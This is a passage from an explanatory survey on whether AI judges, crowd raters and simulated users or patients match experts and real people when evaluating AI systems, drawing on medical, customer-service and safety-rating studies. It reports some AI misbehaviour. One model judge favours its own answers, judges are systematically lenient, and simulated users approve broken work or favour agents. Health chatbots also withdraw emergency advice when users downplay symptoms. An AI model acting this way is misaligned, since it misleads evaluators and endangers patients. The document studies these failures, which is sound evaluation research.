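In an early test in specialist fields, AI judges' verdicts were closer to those of laypeople than to those of experts. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health and had two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists, 20 lay users and a GPT-4 judge then chose the better answer.

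| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 75% | 72% |
| AI judge agrees with experts | 64% | 60% |
| AI judge with expert persona agrees with experts | 68% | 64% |
| AI judge agrees with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| AI judge with expert persona agrees with lay users | 76% | 76% |

The expert persona, an instruction to judge as a dietitian or clinical psychologist would, raised agreement with the experts by four points and lowered agreement with lay users by the same amount. With 25 questions per field, four points is one question, so this is very weak evidence that personas work. Results on narrower questions varied widely. In mental health, the persona cut agreement about which answer was clearer from 70 to 40 percent.

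The judge's shortfall is too large to blame on disagreement among the experts. If a share p of experts prefers the first answer, two randomly chosen experts agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If about 85 percent of the dietitians preferred the same answer on every question, two of them would agree 75 percent of the time, and a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match an individual dietitian 85 percent of the time. If the dietitians were unanimous on half the questions and evenly divided on the rest, two of them would still agree 75 percent of the time, but that judge would match an individual dietitian only 75 percent of the time. The actual judge matched 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

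Newer graders do better in medicine, at least on written criteria. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, the set of health conversations mentioned earlier, and a grader decides whether replies meet them. Researchers usually measure the grader's agreement with physicians by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met." Each F1 score is high only if the grader finds most of the cases where physicians gave that verdict and seldom gives it elsewhere. A grader that marks everything as met therefore cannot have a macro-F1 above 0.5.

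According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (macro-F1 of 0.709). *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 HealthBench judgments and found that it agreed with individual physicians slightly better than other physicians did. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that on 52 English cases, graders agreed with physicians less well than physicians agreed with one another. The table also includes MedHELM, another medical benchmark, whose grader is a panel of language models.

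| Test | Grader with experts | Experts with one another | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench labels, *MeditronFO* | 0.698 | 0.672 | Macro-F1 |
| HealthBench labels, *JHealthBench-L* | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 | Macro-F1 |
| MedHELM, in *EvidenceAgentBench* | 0.47 | 0.43 | Intraclass correlation |

The graders' scores on the HealthBench labels vary less than the physicians' agreement with one another. Whether a grader "matches physicians" therefore depends heavily on the cases and physicians in the sample. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, compared graders with two groups of doctors. The GPT-5.1 grader had a macro-F1 of 0.779 with a group made up mostly of residents, who are still in training, and 0.738 with more senior physicians. The senior group may have been less consistent, or may have applied standards the grader did not share.

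Graders do worse when they have no list of criteria and must rank whole answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs, including pairs that contained their own answers.

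The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, but not on how the others ranked. Averaged over five criteria, the Kendall correlation with the physicians' ranking was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Four systems form six pairs, so on average Gemini ordered about 4.4 pairs as the physicians did and GPT-5.5 only 2.4. A panel of AI judges matched the physicians on 2.8 pairs, fewer than the three expected by chance.

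As a judge, GPT-5.5 favored its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on every criterion. Some of the other disagreement is weak evidence against the AI judges, because the physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equal on accuracy and no judge could reliably predict which would come out ahead. The study may be biased toward OpenEvidence, which supplied the questions from its own users and emailed the surveys. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred it, by a smaller margin.

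*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two comparisons that also found large gaps. In one, ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on real cases. In the other, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little.

Outside medicine the evidence is thinner. The GDPval grader of Patwardhan and colleagues agreed with professionals less than the professionals agreed with one another. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, automated scores tracked experts' scores about as closely as independent human graders' scores tracked one another. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI judge with four legal experts on 50 generated appeal judgments. Their scores correlated at 0.77 on the consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 on the consistency of the facts. *Legal Experts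 Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked models whether extracts from human rights cases explained the outcome. Most kappas with a legal expert were in the range of 0.2 to 0.4 or lower, and these estimates are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents.

### Why their verdicts differ

One common reason AI judges disagree with experts is that they are more lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether medical AI systems show appropriate uncertainty when a question leaves out something they need to know. On 50 replies, four AI judges from different developers all passed more than the stricter of two clinicians did. GPT-5.5 passed 16 replies that this clinician had failed and failed only one that the clinician had passed. For Grok, the most balanced judge, the counts were 10 and 4. Using the stricter clinician as the reference makes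 any judge look lenient, so the size of the gap is weaker evidence than the direction of the errors, which was the same for all four judges.

*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, calculates a judge's agreement with physicians separately for criteria they marked as met and criteria they marked as not met. This exposes leniency that overall agreement would hide, since a judge that passes everything gets 100 percent on the first group and zero on the second. The judge chosen for that project was slightly too strict, so not all judges are lenient. A developer can't always correct leniency by subtracting a constant, because it can vary with the type of criterion. *MeditronFO* found Gemma harsher than GPT-4.1 on one type of HealthBench criterion and more lenient on another.

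Crowd raters and AI judges may also reward features that are easy to see. One of the English-to-German entries that Freitag and colleagues studied was a human paraphrase, worded to differ as much as possible from an existing translation. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, and crowd workers using the simple scale ranked it fifth. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, behind only the other human translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

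Szymanski and colleagues similarly found that their AI judge's explanations tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The dietitians and psychologists often preferred short, well-organized answers, and some psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm an anxious reader. But experts sometimes favor longer answers too. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every system won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer of the two. A judge that favors long answers may therefore predict physicians' verdicts on those criteria rather well, whether or not the longer answers are better.

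Gaps in a judge's knowledge are harder to see from an agreement score. The dietitians rejected answers with misleading claims about carbohydrates, and a psychologist objected strongly to one that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. The AI judge often overlooked such problems and instead repeated details from the answers or checked whether the answers had followed the instructions. Telling a model to act as a dietitian does not give it facts it lacks. But missing knowledge cannot fully explain the disagreement, since the frontier models in the study by Feng and colleagues know far more medicine than GPT-4 did and still ranked the systems differently from the physicians.

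The remaining cause is the rubric, the written instructions for judging. In the empathy study, two experts had a median kappa of 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. A rater can settle the first question by looking for questions in the text, but has to guess at intentions and effects to answer the second. Even physicians working from HealthBench's written criteria can disagree often. In *JHealthBench-L*, two of them agreed on 75.6 percent of decisions, with a kappa of 0.51.

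Rewriting an unclear rubric helps only if the new wording captures what the experts mean. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but not with humans. Hartmann's study shows how this can happen. His instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many people called it generic, apparently because they applied the general definition or went by the singular verb. Models usually followed the instructions and so scored higher, but Hartmann came to think the people had exposed an inconsistency in his categories and decided to revise them.

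### Where crowds and models match experts

AI judges tend to match experts where the evidence is visible in the text and the experts agree with each other. In the empathy study, Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more and 0.74 on practical advice. Across the 21 questions, agreement among experts correlated at 0.67 with their agreement with the model, but at only 0.17 with their agreement with the crowd. Expert agreement is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of where an AI judge will do well, as the dismissive replies show.

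A judge can also match experts because the experts often disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed only 58 percent of the time. By the formula above, even a perfect predictor of the experts' majority would agree with an individual expert at most 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 may have been close to that limit, but with only ten pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from 54 to 80 percent. Formal replacement tests build on comparing a judge with a second expert, but matching a second expert is less impressive here than on a task where experts nearly always agree.

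How the developer sets up the judge probably also matters. Almaghout and colleagues cite Bavaresco and colleagues, who tested 11 models on 20 language tasks and found that the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues found the same, and suggest that developers had trained their models mostly on lay preferences. In the empathy and summary studies, the models were closer to the experts. One difference is that Szymanski and colleagues mainly asked which answer was better overall, whereas Kumar and colleagues asked about specific behaviors and included example annotations in the prompt. No study here varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

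Crowds match experts less often, but they can on simple questions. On whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.70, higher than Gemini's 0.64. Crowd workers also did well at ranking English-to-German translations, where the entries differed widely in quality. Combining people's answers helped on Hartmann's pronouns, where the majority vote beat the average for either group that voted. It did not help on empathy, because the crowd's errors leaned in the same direction and did not cancel out.

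For some purposes the crowd may be the better surrogate even where it disagrees with the experts. One of the conversation datasets that Kumar and colleagues used includes ratings by the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, such as how far a reply made the support seeker feel understood, the crowd came closer to these ratings than the experts did. The median kappa was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's and the support seekers' ratings. Even if it did, a developer who wanted to predict how users would rate a reply would have learned more from the crowd than from the experts, though not much from either.

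## Do simulated users behave and judge like real users?

Crowd raters and AI judges can assess a conversation after it has ended, but testing an assistant in conversation also requires a user who responds to its replies. Developers often simulate this user to avoid hiring people for every test. Unlike synthetic respondents, which only answer survey questions, a simulated user shapes the conversation and can therefore change the test's result.

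### How a simulated user works

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer service agents, which are language models that can look up and change records as well as talk. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, which Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Lost in Simulation*, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the store has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The simulated user receives these instructions, but the agent does not. The test then runs as follows:

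1. The simulated user opens the conversation.
2. The agent replies, sometimes after looking up or changing an order in the store's database. It has to follow the store's policies.
3. The simulated user reads the reply and writes the next message, which means deciding how much to reveal, what to accept and whether to object.
4. The two continue until the simulated user ends the conversation.
5. A program checks whether the database is now in the expected state and whether the agent's replies contained any information the task asked for. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

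The simulated user drives this conversation but does not rate it. In other tests, a language model also judges, in the user's place, whether the task succeeded and how pleasant the service was. Behaving like a user and judging like one are separate skills, so a simulated customer can give accurate ratings and still make the agent's job easier by volunteering every order number.

The agent's score can also hide mistakes by the simulated user. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which checks simulated users on τ-bench-style tasks, found that they broke their instructions in nearly a quarter of the successful runs.

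### Simulated patients and real people

An assistant's success with simulated users can be a poor guide to its success with people. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and health websites. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

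The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients and ran ten conversations for each combination of ten scenarios and three chatbots, 300 in all.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

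People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The chatbots named relevant conditions far more often alone than when working through simulated patients, so the simulation reproduced some of the difficulty of working through a patient. But the drop with simulated patients was little more than half the drop with real people.

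The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the person's first message left out information the chatbot needed. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, but people named one in their final answers only about half as often. A simulated patient has the whole case description throughout the conversation. It also has medical knowledge, despite a prompt stating that it had none. Both probably make it better than a person at describing symptoms and recognizing good suggestions.

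Simulated patients could be too successful on average and still show which scenarios people find hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each chatbot relating people's accuracy on a scenario to the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 means that when simulated patients do ten points better on one scenario than on another, people do too, while a slope of 0 means that the simulated patients' results don't help predict people's.

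| Chatbot | Slope, relevant conditions | Slope, course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 | 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 | 0.20 |

Each line is based on only ten scenarios, so these estimates are imprecise. But the upper ends of the 95 percent confidence intervals for relevant conditions are 0.33, 0.12 and 0.50, all far below 1.

The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The ten runs were therefore more like one patient asking ten times, and more runs would not have helped much. These results come from 2024 models, and Bean and colleagues collected the human data between August and October of that year.

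### How simulated users talk

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with people playing the customer. They recruited 451 US crowd workers, had three of them attempt each task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

People wrote less than GPT-4o and were less polite. Three words or fewer made up 29.0 percent of people's messages, compared with 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's. Politeness markers such as "please" appeared in 15.3 percent of people's messages and 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode when asked to identify himself, and later could not say which order it was. He needed eight turns to complete the return, while GPT-4o needed three, all in full, courteous sentences.

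*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference on planning tasks, such as organizing a trip. Except when choosing gifts, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work step by step.

To summarize such differences, Zhou and colleagues constructed the User-Sim Index. It starts from about 20 measures of how users write and behave. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

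100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

This gives 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o gets 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. Averaging the scores within four groups gives D1 (communication style), D2 (how the user shares information), D3 (questions and uncertainty) and D4 (reactions to errors). The index is then

User-Sim Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

ECE is a calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Eval is 100 minus the average gap between the simulator's ratings and people's, where the gap is a percentage of the rating scale.

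The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Communication style accounts for 42 percent of the difference, ratings for 23 percent, and calibration error for only 4 percent. The index therefore largely measures whether a simulator sounds and rates like a person. For someone who only wants to predict an agent's success rate, the calibration error is a better measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the four lowest indexes, 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people.

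The comparison may understate how difficult real customers can be. GPT-5 checked the crowd workers' role-playing and survey answers, and the team kept only the conversations that passed. In a sample of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including 6 that a human reviewer had accepted. This filter probably removed some careless or uncooperative customers, whom a real business would still have to serve.

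### How simulated users rate

After each conversation, the crowd workers in this study filled in a survey about the agent. Zhou and colleagues had language models rate the same conversations and looked most closely at GPT-5.1. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55 percent of the scale, and overall performance higher by 18 percent. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter than the crowd workers about whether the task had succeeded. Because the models and the crowd workers rated the same conversations, these differences cannot be explained by one group having rated easier conversations.

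τ-bench's automatic score did not predict the users' verdicts well either. People considered the task a success in 70.6 percent of the conversations that scored 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 percent of those that scored 1. This does not show that the program was wrong. A customer cannot see the store's database and may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order. Some of τ-bench's expected results are also faulty. But a company that wants to know whether its customers will be satisfied cannot find out from this score.

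Simulated users sometimes give lower ratings than real users. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and built a "digital twin" of each person to repeat the tasks. The twins' ratings resembled people's on questions such as the relevance of Rufus's answers, but the twins were less satisfied with their own experience. Because the twins rated their own sessions, in which they usually explored different products than the people had, their lower satisfaction may reflect a different experience rather than a stricter standard.

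### Which users simulators resemble

A simulator may predict one group of users better than another. Seshadri and colleagues had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people for most groups. The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

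The simulated user was also GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with it and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100 percent. They then calculated the calibration error for each group of people:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

At difficulty level i, hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations.

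| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's success rate was 11.2 percentage points lower with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English. A developer who tested only with GPT-4o as the user would not have seen this gap. It remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the agent's success rate was 33.4 percent with AAVE speakers and 52.1 percent with Standard American English speakers, although only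 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Differences between countries were not significant. Because race and dialect coincide in the American sample, the study cannot show that dialect itself caused the gap.

Telling the simulator whom to represent did not reliably improve its calibration. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered its calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. The equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points, and for Nigeria it made almost no difference.

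Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9 percent of the failures and the user alone in 40.0 percent. With people, they blamed the agent alone in 24.5 percent and the user alone in 62.2 percent.

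A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect customers who misunderstand the agent or leave out information. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore argues that a simulator should reproduce which conversations fail and how they fail, as well as how many.

### Do simulated users flatter an agent or understate it?

Two of these studies seem to conflict on whether simulated users make an agent look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of people and at a higher rate with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent. Seshadri and colleagues also found overestimates on moderately difficult tasks. Where the agent had succeeded with 60 percent of simulated users, it succeeded with 39.0 percent of American participants. But on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with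 a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of American participants, so the simulation had underestimated the agent.

Part of that last result may come from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks, though this is an inference and they do not discuss it. They used the same five simulated runs to assign a task to a difficulty level and to measure the simulated success rate at that level. An agent that can solve a task 20 percent of the time will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The task then counts as having a success rate of zero, and any success with a real person makes the simulation look too pessimistic. Similarly, a task that the agent solved five times by luck makes the simulation look too optimistic. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results from a few trials to be followed by less extreme ones.

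A rough calculation shows how much regression to the mean could explain. If all underlying success rates are equally likely beforehand, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7. For tasks with no successes, that is 14 percent, so regression to the mean could explain almost half of the 30.8 points. For tasks with three successes, it is 57 percent, which explains only 3 of the 21 points by which the simulation overestimated the agent. Under the same assumption, even a simulator that behaved exactly like people would have a calibration error of about 9 points, compared with the 15.1 observed for all American participants.

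Another of the study's results fits this explanation. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different difficulty level. On the assumption above, about 11 would be expected to move even with the same prompt, so the change may not be a sign that the prompt matters, as they took it to be. But regression to the mean cannot explain the gap between dialects, because both groups attempted the same tasks, sorted in the same way. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem by sorting tasks by the average result of all their simulators.

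The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Simulators that developers built from ordinary assistant models usually overstate an agent's performance overall, and the evidence that they understate it is limited to the hardest tasks, where the method exaggerates the effect. The size of the overstatement depends on the users. On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded with 50.0 percent of simulated users, almost exactly its rate with speakers of Standard American English and 10.6 points above its rate with AAVE speakers, so no single correction would suit both groups.

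The human participants in all three main studies were also role-playing. None of them was really ill or had really ordered a keyboard, and customers with their own money at stake may be less patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) instead compared simulated customers with verified purchases. The simulation was least accurate for people who did not buy, and they are the customers a seller would most like to understand.

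This also casts doubt on one of the better results for simulated users. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the twins' decisions to buy or not matched people's with an F1 score of 0.9. If that score refers to purchases, twins that always bought something would reach it if at least 82 percent of the people did. Only about 2 percent of the twins chose the same product as their human counterparts.

### Do stronger models make better simulated users?

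Stronger models do not reliably behave more like people. Zhou and colleagues found that the User-Sim Index rose with general ability among OpenAI's models but not consistently among others. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on calibration error and ratings, but its writing and behavior were less like a customer's, especially in how it reacted to errors.

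Newer models may make the agent's task easier when they play the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as simulated users. The agent's success rate was 82.4 to 84.4 percent with these models, compared with 63.6 percent with human users. Zhou and colleagues reported the same human figure, but with a GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the gap comes from its stronger agent.

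This is probably because developers train assistant models to be helpful and explicit, which customers often are not. Phan and colleagues found the opposite error in two pretrained Qwen3.5 models, which lowered the agent's success rate by about 15 points. In their tests, the simulators trained specifically for the role all came within 10.3 points of the human figure, closer than any general-purpose model. One was their own MIMESIS, trained partly on conversations annotated with users' unspoken reasons and reactions.

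Training a model to simulate users does not guarantee realism, though. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues trained user models on real conversations and found that assistants performed substantially worse with them, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. But a simulator can also lower an assistant's success by simulating people badly. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialized simulators, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. The team attributes this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

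Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to people's 11 percent. But its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

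### Sounding real and being useful

A simulated user that passes for a person may not be a good test of an agent. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They were wrong 46 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulated user could pass this test and still approve software that does not work.

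Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team, show in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that such faults easily go undetected. They planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favoring one agent, and checked whether existing methods of evaluating simulators gave the faulty versions lower scores.

| Source of the evaluation method | Planted faults detected |
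|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 6 of 10 |
| *SWE-Together* | 6 of 10 |
| VISTA | 5 of 10 |
| *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* | 0 of 10 |

None of the four methods detected favoritism toward an agent, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The team had adapted these methods to a setting where users and agents produce software and documents together, so the originals may do better on the tasks they were designed for. The team's own method detected all ten faults, but they had developed it after seeing what the others missed. When they applied it to six simulators, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

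A developer choosing between two agents mainly needs to rank them correctly, and the ranking would not change if simulated users made both look better by the same amount. The τ-bench studies cannot show whether the effect is equal across agents, because each tested people with only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers compare agents broadly with simulated users, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds.

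### Finding failures before users do

Simulated users are more dependable for finding faults than for estimating how common they are. To show that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, a simulated patient only has to say something a real patient might say, even if it isn't typical.

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients in this way on three WhatsApp health services: a hearing program in South Africa, diabetes coaching in Kenya and respiratory screening in India. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the patients' messages from a description of a person and a situation. Local experts checked these descriptions against real conversations. Because simulated users are too cooperative by default, the team instructed the model to resist advice and play down symptoms.

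This exposed a serious fault in the chatbots, which usually recognized an emergency at first but withdrew their advice when the user downplayed it. One simulated user in Kenya was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed her baby moving less. After she said that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that a few small movements could be normal. Satisfaction ratings would probably not reveal this fault, since a worried user may welcome the reassurance.

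In Kenya, the chatbots initially maintained their emergency advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. After the team changed the prompts and the surrounding software, the chatbots maintained it in all 9. Some failures were unrelated to the language model's medical judgment. In one case, the software closed the conversation when the user said something polite, although the chatbot had just raised an urgent concern about her blood pressure. A test that gave the model only single questions would have missed this failure.

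The results do not show how much safer the services became for real patients, because the study did not compare its failure rates with those among real users. The team also added scenarios as testing went on, which makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Some of the services were already live when they were tested. Mittal and the other lead author work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulation. One of the corrected chatbots still mishandled the case of a child with suspected meningitis. It no longer told the parent that the infection might be clearing up, but it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

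## Can paid panels or simulated respondents speak for an affected public?

A simulated customer or patient stands in for someone who uses a system. But an AI system can also affect people who never use it, such as job applicants an employer uses it to screen, or a group that its images caricature. Developers can't ask everyone in this affected public, so they pay a panel of raters or have a language model simulate the public's answers.

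### How verdicts differ between groups

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. They later excluded 19 raters for poor work. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, such as whether it contained harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation. A "yes" to any question counted as a verdict of unsafe.

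In-house safety experts also labeled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34 percent of them. The experts chose unsafe where the majority chose safe in 30 percent of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may object to things that don't bother an ordinary reader, such as a chatbot promoting a brand. This crowd is too lenient for a developer who wants to enforce its own policy, but the experts may be too strict for one who wants to know what the public objects to.

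Groups of ordinary raters differ from one another too. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts from 637 people. They recruited about equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. A randomly chosen Black rater finds an image more harmful than a randomly chosen White rater does with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure is 0.55 for women and men, and only 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations.

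These gaps are small, so knowing a rater's group does little to predict their verdict on any one image. But the gaps still change the outcome for some images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. Among the 450 images they had selected for possible bias, they found 24 to 28 such images for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. Chance probably accounts for some of these, because only about six raters from each ethnic group saw a given image and the draws reused the same people.

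Looking at one demographic characteristic at a time can hide differences in how people judge safety. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found no clear effect of race or gender alone on safety ratings. But White and South Asian women reported more risks than men of the same race, while Asian women reported fewer. A panel with the right share of women and of each racial group could therefore still be unrepresentative if, for example, it had too few South Asian women.

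Demographic groups also differ in how they judge qualities other than safety. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 1,095 Americans and Germans rated chatbot replies. Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated the replies 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

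### What a majority vote removes

Suppose a reply offends every member of a group that makes up 20 percent of the public, and nobody else. A developer draws raters at random and takes a majority vote. The probability that the vote goes the group's way is:

| Raters | Probability of a verdict of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 0.4% |

Hiring more raters makes the majority's verdict more reliable, and so makes it more certain that the group's verdict disappears.

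In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the DICES data to compare demographic groups' safety verdicts with those of the overall majority. For each group, they trained a simple model to predict the group's majority verdict from a conversation's content, then compared its rules with those of a model trained on everyone's majority verdict. Most groups had rules of their own that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. In one comparison between groups, college-educated raters considered a chatbot's suggestion of tea for a cough unsafe, possibly because they saw it as medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less did not.

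This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the groups are small, and Oesterling and colleagues apparently included the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. The models Oesterling and colleagues used can also add only reasons to call a reply unsafe, so they would miss a minority that considers the majority too strict.

A minority verdict doesn't always express a different standard. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters had misunderstood the task and flagged conversations because the user was offensive, even though the chatbot had replied safely. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, similarly cautions that the dissenter in a 2-to-1 vote may simply have misread the post. Telling these cases apart requires several raters from each group, because a shared standard will show up in many of their verdicts and a mistake usually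 won't.

Whose verdicts a majority vote discards depends on whom the developer recruits. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, majority votes typically default to a Western, White, male perspective. In DICES, however, women were the largest gender group and the youngest generation was the largest age group, and their rules were among the closest to the overall majority's.

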